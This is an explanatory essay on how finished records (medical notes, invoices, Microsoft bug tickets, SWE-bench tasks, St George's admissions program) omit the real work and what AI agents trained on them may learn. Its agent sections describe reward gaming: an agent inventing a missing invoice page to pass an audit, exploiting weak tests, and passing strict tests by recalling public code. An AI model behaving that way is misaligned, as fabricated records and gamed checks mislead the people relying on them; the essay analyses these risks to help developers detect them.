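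Medical notes can also support clinical work. In *Cooperative Epistemic Work in Medical Practice*, Bansler, Havn and colleagues describe how physicians' notes combine into a shared narrative that explains the course of a patient's illness. But in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin found that most of the documents nurses write for administrative purposes go into the official record, while most of those they write for clinical purposes do not, although nurses find the clinical documents more useful. An AI developer who bought only the official record would miss most of those clinical documents.

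### The invoice with a missing page

Accountants are much stricter than psychiatrists about what a file must contain, so an accounting office is a good place to see whether people still assemble the record after the event. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) studied one at a large corporation in the summer of 1979, taping and transcribing conversations. Suchman worked at a Xerox research center in Palo Alto when computer scientists hoped to automate office procedures and were finding them surprisingly hard to write down.

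The official procedure for paying a supplier was simple. The purchasing office issued a purchase order and sent a copy to accounting. The receiving department ticked off the goods on a list as they arrived and sent accounting a copy. When the supplier's invoice came, a clerk checked it against both documents. After payment, the clerk filed the three papers behind a copy of the check.

The taped case began with an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. Before the clerk, whom Suchman calls K, could pay it, the office had to establish that the claim was legitimate, and its own records were a mess. The purchase order was missing. According to the receiving list, all eight items had arrived, but the invoices in the paid file covered only items 3 and 8. On paper the company still owed for six items, but the supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would complete the order.

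K and the supervisor, R, agreed that there must be another payment. R started going through the supplier's whole folder while K reread the papers they already had. K noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only page 2 of a longer one. The tax on it was $117, which did not match the goods listed, so the lost first page must have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5. Two packing slips attached to the papers fitted this explanation. The office had apparently already paid for those four items in the same check as item 8.

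R told K to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for page 1 in return. The published transcript ends there. Suchman explains that in such cases, once the clerks have worked out what happened, they pay "as though the record were complete" and then fill in any missing documents.

If the supplier sent the page, anyone who opened the file a year later would have found an ordinary two-page invoice with a check in front of it. The prescribed papers would not have recorded the search, the tax arithmetic or the bargain over the phone. An analyst comparing the file with the official procedure might have found little wrong beyond a missing purchase order, and nothing if K had found or replaced that too.

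Suchman denies that the clerks were faking. They cared whether the company owed the money, and they settled that before they tidied the file. But they also had to leave a file that a critical stranger, such as an outside auditor, could read at any time as evidence of orderly business, and the stranger would judge it by the official procedure. The clerks therefore treated the procedure as a description of what the finished file should contain and worked out for themselves how to produce it, which is why records follow the official procedure even when the work took a different route.

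Hospitals have since made some of this repair a separate job. Pine and Bossen (2020), in *Good organizational reasons for better medical records*, observed clinical documentation integrity specialists, who prompt doctors and nurses to write notes that medical coders can use. The specialists cared about clinical accuracy and about not wasting clinicians' time, but they focused their limited attention mainly on what the hospital could be reimbursed for. The notes improved only in some respects, and a developer who wanted to learn about medicine from them might have chosen different improvements.

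### Why organizations keep rules and work apart

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations live with a gap between their daily work and their formal structure, meaning the organization chart, job titles, goals and written policies. The usual view was that organizations adopt a formal structure to coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan argued that they also adopt it because laws, professions and public opinion expect them to, and that looking proper helps an organization get money and survive.

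General rules often suit particular cases badly. A school may have to teach a government curriculum that is wrong for its pupils. If managers enforced every rule strictly, the work would suffer, and if they inspected the work closely, they would only create a public record of failures. Organizations commonly respond with what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the formal structure in place for outsiders to see, while employees solve practical problems informally and nobody inspects closely. Their goals also drift toward things that are easy to certify. Hospitals aim to treat patients and schools to produce graduates, and both tend to avoid collecting figures on how many patients got well or how much the students learned. A developer looking for a training score in their records would find many proxy labels.

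Like Suchman, Meyer and Rowan do not see this as fraud. People who assume their colleagues act in good faith often work hard to make things come out right, and inspection can damage that effort. The paper is theoretical and has no measurements of its own, but it suggests where the gap between records and work should be widest. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker has to keep its procedures reasonably close to what happens on the factory floor. It is much harder to tell whether a school or a government office has done its job well. By this reasoning, a parts supplier's shipping log should be a better guide to the work than a school's compliance forms, even if both look equally complete.

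### Doctors' notes compared with recordings

To measure the gap, someone has to watch the work and then read the record. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) did this in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. They studied nine resident physicians, licensed doctors still training in a specialty, during 180 patient visits to the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. Twelve observers made audio recordings and used a checklist for the physical examination. Two were senior emergency physicians, and ten were students who had scored above 97% on a video test of how well they recognized the steps of an examination.

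The researchers initially told the doctors that the study was about how doctors spend their time, so that nobody would write unusually careful notes. Three of the original twelve doctors withdrew over privacy concerns after learning the real purpose.

The comparison covered two standard parts of a note, the review of systems and the physical examination. In the review of systems, the doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 "systems" of the body, such as the heart or the skin. Doctors often ended the review by writing that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took to mean that the doctor had covered all 14.

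| Part of the note | Systems recorded | Confirmed by observation |
|---|---|---|
| Review of systems, with "all others negative" counted as 14 | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| Review of systems, ignoring that statement | 1,304 | 707 (54.2%) |
| Physical examination, checkable entries only | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

The median note listed 14 body systems as reviewed, while the median recording supported only five. The researchers counted in the doctors' favor. When a symptom could belong to more than one system, they counted as many systems as possible for the conversation and as few for the note.

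The notes were fairly reliable about the area of the patient's complaint, but much less reliable about the rest of the body. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the recorded examination of that region was unsupported in 3 of 55 instances (5%), while the recorded ear, nose and throat examination was unsupported in 27 of 33 (82%).

The sample was small, with nine doctors from one training program, and an unconfirmed entry isn't necessarily false. An observer could have missed a quick look at the throat or been elsewhere when the doctor came back. But among patients who came in with ear, nose or throat problems, the observers confirmed all eight recorded examinations of that region, so they could evidently recognize one. Missed observations probably explain some of the unconfirmed entries but are unlikely to explain most of them.

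Since 1995 the US government's health insurance programs have tied payment to what doctors write down, and electronic record systems can insert standard text automatically. Berdahl and colleagues discuss both as likely influences on doctors' notes, although their study could not separate the two, and they want payers to stop rewarding long notes. The government had already announced new documentation rules for outpatient office visits, starting in 2021. Office notes from before and after that change could therefore differ in style even if doctors examined patients the same way.

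### What an agent might learn from finished files

These studies are of people, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Finished files contain the result of repair work but not the repair itself, so a model trained on them may learn to produce a defensible file without learning how to find out what happened.

The invoice case could mislead a model in two ways, depending on which version of the file the developer uses. In the final version the papers match, so the model gets no practice with papers that don't. In the version from the day of payment, the purchase order and the first page of the invoice are missing, and the clerk pays anyway, for a good reason that isn't in the data. Imitation learning would make the model more likely to pay when papers don't match.

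An agent that puts papers in order would still be useful, because the job is tedious, but someone has to establish the facts first, as K and R did. An agent trained to predict the contents of complete files can fill an empty field with whatever usually goes there. If a patient has stomach pain and the field for the ears is empty, the agent would probably enter a normal finding, because doctors' notes are full of normal findings whether or not the doctor looked. No one need intend to deceive, unlike when staff falsify records to meet a target, but the next doctor may still think the ears were examined.

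Reinforcement learning could make this worse if the reward depends only on whether a file passes an audit. An invented page 1 with plausible prices might score as well as the real page, and inventing it would be quicker than phoning the supplier. A developer could test for this fairly easily by removing pages from some practice files and checking whether the agent asks the supplier, reports the gap or carries on as if nothing were wrong.

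Suchman offered software designers a choice that still applies. They could treat office work as a list of steps, leaving people to do the detective work before entering anything into the system, or they could build a system that helped with the detective work. Suchman thought full automation was neither possible nor desirable. An AI agent can attempt tasks that software in 1983 could not do, such as searching a folder of scanned invoices, noticing that the tax is wrong and writing to the supplier. But the agent still has to learn when a search is necessary, and completed files are poor training material for that.

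### How much messages and click traces preserve

Company archives contain more than finished files, which is a good reply to much of the worry. If K and R worked in an office today, R might ask for page 1 in a chat message and K might email the supplier. Both messages could end up in an archive like Spirit's. Software like that used by T-Tech could also record which documents K opened, and in what order. A model could learn from enough of these traces that experienced clerks reread the old invoices and contact the supplier before they pay a doubtful bill. Developers who want agents to handle exceptions have good reason to pay more for such records than for completed forms.

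How much of people's reasoning the traces capture depends on where they do it. K and R talked across a desk, and their reasoning is on record only because Suchman taped the conversation. A click trace would have shown K opening the invoice for item 8, perhaps for longer than usual, but not that the tax looked wrong. A short message like "found it, go ahead" may also be impossible to link to an invoice, because colleagues who both know which one they mean don't need to quote its number.

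In the emergency department, a trace could show that a doctor had inserted a whole block of normal findings with one click, and a developer could then give less weight to text that nobody typed. The trace would not show whether the doctor had looked in the patient's ears beforehand; Berdahl and colleagues needed an observer in the room to check that.

A company could fill some of the remaining gaps by asking its clerks to write down, for a month or so, why they paid each invoice whose papers didn't match. This would have given K a place to note that the tax was wrong. Clerks might still make their reasoning sound neater than it was, which is why Suchman preferred recordings to interviews.

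## What bug tickets at Microsoft leave out

Software teams write down far more of their work than the clerks Suchman taped did. A bug, or fault in a program, normally gets a ticket in a bug database. A repository stores the code and each saved change to it, called a commit, with the change's author and date. If thorough records were enough to reconstruct office work, we would expect to see it in software.

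Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, checked this at Microsoft. They randomly picked nine recently closed bugs from three product divisions, and asked a customer support engineer for a tenth that had come in through customer support. For each bug they collected what the database held, then contacted the last people who had touched the ticket and worked backwards. When somebody mentioned an email or a specification, the researchers read it and looked for its writer. They interviewed 26 people in all.

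### One bug, four layers of evidence

The researchers kept four histories of each bug, each using more evidence than the one before. The table shows how many events and people they found for two of the bugs.

| Evidence | Failed build test: events | People | Customer's bug: events | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket and its audit trail, read by software | 6 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Emails and other repositories added, matched by software | 33 | 14 | 78 | 25 |
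| A person reads all of it and connects the pieces | 34 | 12 | 149 | 41 |
| Interviews added | 34 | 13 | 220 | 41 |

The first bug began when an automated test of a new software build failed, and its history lasted two weeks. The ticket lacked a link to the code that fixed the problem, the cause of the failure, and any account of what people did about it. It also named an owner who had no real part in the work. Emails added 27 events to the history and doubled the number of people in it. Software can count who wrote to whom, but it can't easily pick out the useful messages from the many useless ones, and 197 bystanders were following this bug.

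A closer reading of the evidence changed the researchers' account of the bug more than it changed the number of events they counted. Somebody had diagnosed the bug correctly early on, but colleagues ignored the diagnosis in the rush of emails. They had also resolved the bug before anyone created the ticket. The interviews added no events to the total, but they helped the researchers understand a struggle over which group was responsible for the bug. An event log of this case could therefore have nearly the right number of steps and still explain them poorly.

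The customer's bug was harder to reconstruct, even judging by event counts alone. Software found 78 of the 220 events eventually identified, and 71 were found only through interviews.

### Errors and omissions in the tickets

Seven of the ten tickets contained wrong or misleading information, and all ten were incomplete. Even when Aranda and Venolia used every electronic trace they could find, nine of the ten histories lacked important details.

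To see whether the ten bugs were typical, the researchers sent a 54-question survey to 1,500 Microsoft developers, testers and program managers. Respondents were asked to reread the ticket and emails for the last bug they had helped to close, then answer questions about it. Only 110 people replied, so the percentages below are rough. The study was about how people coordinate, so the last column, which is about models, is an inference.

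| Problem | What the researchers found | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong field | 10% of respondents said the resolution was inaccurate | To give the wrong reason for closing a ticket |
| Missing link to the fix | 23% of the bugs fixed with new code had no link to it | That people closed these tickets without changing anything |
| Missing explanation | The cause was missing, incomplete or wrong for 26% of bugs, and the corrective action for 35% | To close a ticket without finding the cause |
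| Wrong people | The listed owner was driving the work for only 34% of bugs | To assign new bugs to people who won't fix them |
| Missing or misdated events | Most face-to-face talks left no trace, and people forgot to close some fixed bugs | To skip the conversation, and to misjudge how long a fix takes |

The reasons for decisions were among the hardest things to recover. One team met daily to sort through a large number of bugs and discussed most of them for a minute or less. An agent that imitates the resulting tickets would treat a hurried decision not to fix something as settled policy. In another case, a developer saved hundreds of new lines of code shortly after a colleague found the bug. The developer had copied them from the code of his former employer, which Microsoft had bought, but a model that estimates effort from dates would greatly overestimate how fast he programmed.

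Aranda and Venolia blamed the effort it takes to record this kind of information, and did not think Microsoft was unusually careless. Their explanation differs from the one for the clinic, where staff wanted to satisfy outsiders, and it would apply to most companies. They allowed that open-source projects might do better, since volunteers scattered around the world have to put most things in writing.

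### Which fixes get linked to a ticket

Open-source projects have gaps of their own. A programmer who fixes a reported bug is supposed to put its number in the note attached to the commit, such as "fixes bug 123", but often forgets or doesn't bother. Anyone building a data set of bugs and their fixes usually gets only the pairs with a number. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, asked whether those pairs resemble the rest. For severity, a fair sample would satisfy

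P(severity | linked) = P(severity | fixed)

which means that serious bugs make up the same share of the linked fixes as of all fixed bugs.

In the Apache web server project, programmers had linked 63% of the fixed minor bugs but only 15% of the "blockers", the bugs severe enough to stop other work. Data from Gnome and Eclipse, two other large projects, showed the same tendency. The researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed people take more care with serious problems.

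Suppose a project fixed 100 blockers and 100 minor bugs and linked them at Apache's rates. The data set would contain 15 blockers and 63 minor bugs, so blockers would fall from half of the fixes to 19%. An agent trained on it would get little practice with emergencies, and a good average score could hide that.

Experience also mattered in Eclipse, where the person who closed a typical linked bug had already closed 457 others, compared with 188 for fixed bugs in general. The smaller AspectJ project showed no such bias. Three people had closed 81% of its bugs, and each linked 20% to 30% of the bugs they closed, whatever the severity.

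Bird and colleagues tested whether this bias affects a trained system using BugCache, a program that keeps a running list of the places in the code most likely to have bugs. When they trained it only on minor bugs, it predicted minor bugs better than critical ones. When they trained it on bugs closed by experienced people, it did poorly on those closed by beginners. Still, the harm is much less well established than the bias itself. The training sets were deliberately extreme, and the researchers had to test on linked bugs as well, because nobody knew where the unlinked fixes were. *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (2012), a researcher's blog post, reported preliminary results in which the effect on prediction could be negligible under some conditions.

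### Bug reports that were not about bugs

A correctly linked ticket can still have the wrong label. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) spent 725 hours examining 7,401 closed reports from five open-source Java projects, reading the discussion and, where necessary, the code change. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as requests for improvements or corrections to the documentation.

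A user of the Tomcat web server reported that the program ignored a setting. The developers resolved the report by correcting the spelling of the setting's name in the documentation. A coding agent that took the "bug" label at face value might search the program for a nonexistent fault, or change the program to accept the misspelled name.

Herzig and colleagues suggest that reports are mislabeled because the person who reports a problem chooses the category, often without knowing how the program works, and because many trackers select "bug" by default. In their account, the developer who later understands the problem could correct the label but gains nothing by doing so.

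These labels had a large effect on counts of how many bugs each file has had, a common use of the data. On average across the five projects, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug, by the researchers' definition. A model trained on those counts would partly learn where people change code, so a file under active development would look faulty.

The definition of a bug is arguable. The researchers classed a complaint about heavy memory use as a request for improvement, but a user whose server had run out of memory would probably call it a bug. They acknowledge that different rules would produce different numbers. But they may also have missed some mislabeled reports, because the second reader checked only those the first had marked as mislabeled. The category matters a great deal for an agent that decides which tickets to handle first, though it may not matter much for one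 that only does the work described in a ticket.

### Coding agents trained and tested on tickets

Developers now turn the same kind of records into exercises for coding agents. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, established this method. It uses pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub that mention an issue, GitHub's name for a ticket. The agent receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then grade the agent's fix. Some, usually written for the original fix, must change from failing to passing, while others check that nothing else has broken.

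This method leaves out any fix whose author didn't mention an issue, so it may inherit the bias that Bird and colleagues found. It can also pair a fix with the wrong issue. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a pull request that somebody had accidentally linked to an unrelated issue. It also reports that the issue and the fix did not match properly in 68 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had already screened. In 12 of these, the person who reported the problem had supplied missing details later in the discussion. Open-source projects keep such discussions in writing, but the agent sees only the original description. Developers build training sets in the same way, so these mismatches can also teach a model to produce incomplete or unrelated fixes.

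Hidden tests can also reject a correct fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an older model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In one, the issue asked for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working fix that used another name would fail. The audit covered only those 138 tasks, and the defective ones make up about 16% of the full set.

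OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. It notes that people wrote the issues and pull requests to work with one another, often through long exchanges, and wrote the tests to check one particular change.

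Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models as judges to look for overly strict tests in both benchmarks. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged issue was a request to stop a date-selection form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test accepted only a fix that returned the exact text "0-0-0", which was not in the issue.

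They then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed, and 61% passed. Some of those may still be wrong, because looser tests let more through. When the researchers forced the same loosening on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The size of the gap suggests that many of the rejected fixes were sound.

A strict test does more damage in training than in a benchmark. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a correct fix with the wrong wording gets no reward, and the surest way to pass is to know what the original programmers wrote. OpenAI saw a similar case during testing, when a task required an option called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, solved the task after its reasoning mentioned that the real project had added such an option around that version. Rewarding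 that behavior would train an agent to remember public code, which is of little use in a company whose code it has never seen.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough repair so far. It corrected or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of those had faults in the grading software or its setup rather than in the ticket, but another 141 had tests that required something the instructions never stated. The best system, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The best score on the original version was 80.3%, but scores on that version are now mainly of historical interest. *TestJack* (2026) also found vague instructions in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark outside this family.

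### What a test can check

Despite these defects, a developer can check an agent's fix by running the code. Herzig and colleagues recommended tests to remedy bad labels, since a test that reproduces the reported fault confirms that the fault existed. A ticket with the wrong owner and no stated cause can still make a good training task if the description is clear and the test is sound, because the reward doesn't depend on the other fields.

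Developers can also correct a faulty test and run it again on the same work. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), three fixes that a strict test had rejected passed after repairs, and a wrong fix that a weak test had accepted failed. When Dan and colleagues corrected a task's instructions, they had a second engineer solve the task from the text alone, and kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Their engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours each. That is practical for a benchmark, but at the same rate a training set of 100,000 tickets would take about 200,000 hours.

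Tests sometimes miss bugs. Dan and colleagues discarded one task because a storage function that stored nothing would have passed its tests, and agents sometimes exploit such gaps. More fundamentally, tests check how a program behaves, not whether the team should have delayed a release to fix the bug or whether "by design" was a fair answer to the customer. An agent that sorts and closes tickets makes those decisions, and its developer would have to learn them from the fields that Aranda and Venolia found unreliable.

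Some other office work allows partial checks. Software can confirm that a ledger balances or that an invoice's tax matches the goods listed, but not that the company still owes the money. There is no test for approving a purchase, answering a complaint or choosing which of two customers to help first. The outcome may not become clear for months, if ever.

People have to judge the results of work like this. In OpenAI's GDPVal benchmark, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach OpenAI calls "resource-intensive".

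## An admissions program that copied past decisions

When no test can check a decision, a developer can still measure how often an agent agrees with the people who used to make it. St George's Hospital Medical School in London did this with a computer program in 1979. A member of staff wrote the program's rules by hand and adjusted them to match the decisions of human selectors, much as imitation learning adjusts a model's parameters. The case is therefore useful evidence about what copying such decisions can do, although the program was not an AI agent.

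### Building the program

St George's rejected most applicants on the first reading of their application forms. According to *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), the school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed.

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the readers. He found the work slow and hoped a program would be more consistent than a group of people. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how he studied the way he and his colleagues screened the forms, then wrote a program to imitate it. He kept modifying the program until, in 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. That year the panel and the program both graded the applicants. By 1982 the program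 was doing all the initial screening.

The national application form had no question about race. The program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, sorted people into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and changed their scores accordingly. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, according to IEEE Spectrum's account of the official inquiry, and being a woman lowered it by three on average.

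### How the bias came to light

Several people at the school knew about these rules long before outsiders did. In a first-hand account, *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), former St George's senior lecturer Joe Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum also mentions an internal review, in which staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only marginal effects. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, warned that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

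In November 1986 Collier was passing the office where Evans was entering application forms, and happened to see questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. Franglen then came in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse."

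Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote the next day to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. Its 1988 report found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. If those 60 had done as well at interview as the other interviewees, about 42 would have received an offer. The school tried to trace people it might have harmed and offered places to three of them.

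St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what was happening elsewhere. The figures come from lists of students who took their final exams between 1982 and 1984. A medical degree takes about five years, so most of those students had entered before the program took over, and the 12% mainly reflects the choices of the human selectors.

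Such percentages are also of little use without knowing how many people with non-European names applied, and nobody could work that out from forms that didn't record race. The program used a guess at each applicant's race to score them, but the school had no proper record of race to check the result against. The Commission recommended adding a question about race to the national form.

### What the agreement rate measured

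The 1979 trial was a reasonable test of whether the program could stand in for the panel, but it could not show whether the panel chose well, because it used the panel's gradings as the standard. Lowry and Macpherson likewise wrote that the program added no new bias and only reproduced what the selectors were already doing.

A trial like this can even favor the more biased of two programs. Suppose a program matches the panel's decision to interview or reject for 1,900 of 2,000 applicants, or 95%. The programmer then removes the penalties for names and sex, and 60 applicants whom both the panel and the program had rejected now get interviews. If the number of interviews is fixed, 60 others lose theirs. Assuming the program had also agreed with the panel about those 60, it now matches only 1,780 decisions, or 89%. Anyone who judged the two versions by their agreement with the panel would choose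 the one with the penalties.

Agreement is still worth measuring. Disagreeing with experienced selectors half the time would need a very good explanation, and in many cases the selectors would be right. But the agreement rate doesn't show which disagreements are the program's errors and which correct the selectors' errors, so somebody has to read the disputed forms.

### How a preference becomes a number

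An admissions program can end up penalizing foreign names without anyone at the school setting out to penalize them. Suppose an early version scores only exam grades. It rates some applicants higher than the panel does, and most of them have non-European names. The programmer tries subtracting points for those names, and the program's scores match the panel's more closely, so he keeps the rule. He then tries different sizes of penalty and keeps the one that fits best, perhaps without ever asking why it fits.

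The resulting number can be an average of readers who behaved very differently. If three of ten readers marked applicants with foreign names down by 50 points and the other seven didn't mark them down, the average penalty would be 15 points. Before the program, such an applicant would have had a 70% chance of getting a reader who applied no penalty. With the program, every such applicant would lose 15 points, even after the three readers retired. The total number of unfair rejections might go up or down, since 15 points matters only to applicants near the cutoff.

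A written rule, however, is much easier to find. Collier tested the program by entering one application form twice, but a human reader would have recognized the form the second time. IEEE Spectrum argues that the school got caught only because it had put its biases into a program, which gave the Commission concrete evidence. That seems right, although the evidence had been available to staff for years. The Commission criticized them because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report the bias.

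In a language model trained on the same decisions, any such preference would be spread across a huge number of parameters rather than written as a line that subtracts 15 points, and reading the parameters would not reveal it. Collier's test would still work, because it requires only the model's answers to two versions of the same application.

### The missing results of rejected applicants

A school could avoid copying its selectors by training a program on how students turned out, but it would first need a measure of success. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, suggests that finding one might be the hardest part, since there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor. Even if everyone accepted final exams as the measure, the school would have no results for the applicants it turned away. Banks have the same problem, known as selective labels,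 with borrowers they refused.

In this invented example, 200 people with identical grades apply to a medical school, and the selectors prefer European names.

| | European names | Non-European names |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted | 60 | 20 |
| Admitted and passed | 54 | 19 |
| Rejected, result unknown | 40 | 80 |

The school would like to know what share of each group would have passed if it had admitted them all:

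P(pass) = P(pass | admitted) × P(admitted) + P(pass | rejected) × P(rejected)

For applicants with non-European names, the share who would have passed is 0.95 × 0.2 plus an unknown pass rate × 0.8. That share is 19% if all 80 rejected applicants would have failed and 99% if all would have passed. For the other group the range is 54% to 94%, so the log is consistent with either group having the higher share. A larger log with the same proportions would leave both ranges just as wide, and no log includes people who never applied.

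A program learns different things from this log depending on how its developer treats the blank results for rejected applicants. If the developer drops those applicants, the pass rate is 90% for applicants with European names and 95% for those with non-European names, so a non-European name looks like an advantage. This may only mean that the selectors set a higher bar for applicants with non-European names. If the developer counts every rejection as a failure, the rates become 54% and 19%, which makes the selectors' prejudice look justified.

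Some researchers fill in some of the blanks in roughly this second way. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argued that standard statistical corrections often fail here, and proposed using cases on which experts consistently agree. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the method marks a case as a bad outcome when several decision-makers tend to reject it. That may be sensible when doctors agree about an X-ray, but it would have been a mistake at St George's, because selectors who shared a prejudice would also have agreed with one another. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest their approach can also help check whether training on such data risks systematic discrimination.

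Selectors may also have known things the log leaves out. Perhaps the 20 admitted applicants with non-European names had outstanding references. The rejected 80 would then be weaker than their grades suggest, and the 95% pass rate would be a poor guide to how many of them would have passed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

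*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get an exact answer. Among people with the same recorded details, selection must be unrelated to how they would have turned out. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of selection. Without these assumptions, the method can give only a range of possible answers, and only for some measures of error.

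### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, found a partial way around the missing results by studying American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime or failed to appear. But courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others.

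Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100. The researchers have an algorithm rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk. They then treat the riskiest 20 as jailed, which leaves 70 released, as many as under the strict judge. The outcomes for all 70 are known because the lenient judge did release them. If 7 of them failed to appear in court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm did better at the same release rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* reports that the researchers used this technique, which they call contraction, to show that algorithms can outperform some judges.

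The comparison needs several assumptions:

- The two judges must get similar defendants. If the strict judge sits on the days when the police bring in violent cases, the difference in results may come from the defendants.
- The judges should differ mainly in how much risk they accept. If the lenient judge is also better at reading people in court, the 90 released defendants will be safer than their files suggest, and the algorithm will get credit for the judge's skill.
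- The algorithm must accept the 10 detentions that the lenient judge made, because nobody knows what those defendants would have done.

The method therefore works only for stricter decisions. It can't show what would happen if a court released people whom every judge jails. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary by a Google DeepMind researcher, reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues have since improved on such rules of thumb and tried their methods on criminal justice data.

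St George's would have had trouble using this approach after 1982, because one program screened every applicant and there was no lenient reader to compare with a strict one. A company that gives all its purchase approvals to a single agent would lose the same kind of evidence. It could keep some of that evidence by sending a random tenth of the requests to human managers, as long as the managers do not see the agent's answer first.

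### Interviewing people the log says little about

An organization can also collect some of the missing results by accepting people it is unsure about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this idea on applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company, using two models that were not language models. One was a conventional model that picked the applicants most likely to be hired if the company interviewed them. The other gave extra credit for uncertainty, so if two applicants both had a 20% predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain estimate higher, because interviewing that person would provide more information.

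| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose people the company was much more likely to hire, but the conventional one, which favored the kinds of people with a good record in the data, cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because Li and colleagues used past applications and could not interview anyone the company had passed over. "Hired" is also a proxy label, because it records the company's later opinion of an applicant.

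The study is also good evidence against using agreement with recruiters as a target. Among applicants who got interviews, how strongly the recruiters would have favored them had almost no relationship to whether the company hired them. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' picks did no better than lenient recruiters' picks, so the strict recruiters do not seem to have been spotting hidden talent. The study also included performance ratings and promotions for a small group of employees. A model trained to mimic the recruiters predicted these less well than the models trained on hiring results.

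The downside of exploration depends on the setting. An interview takes about an hour, so a company can reasonably interview some people it would normally reject. A bank that lends to doubtful borrowers to find out who repays could lose a lot more money, and few people would want a medical school to experiment by admitting applicants who might become unsafe doctors.

### Language models and past decisions

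Researchers are now training language models on recorded decisions in much the way Franglen built his program. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small language model on US mortgage applications from 2024. The public files show whether the lender approved each application, but not whether the borrower repaid. The model wrote out its reasoning, an explanation and a decision, and earned a reward of 1 if the decision matched the lender's and 0 if it didn't. After training, it matched 84.5% of decisions, up from 62.7%. GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, matched 63.9%. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications in the data, so if the test cases had the same mix, approving every application would have matched more decisions than GPT-5 did.

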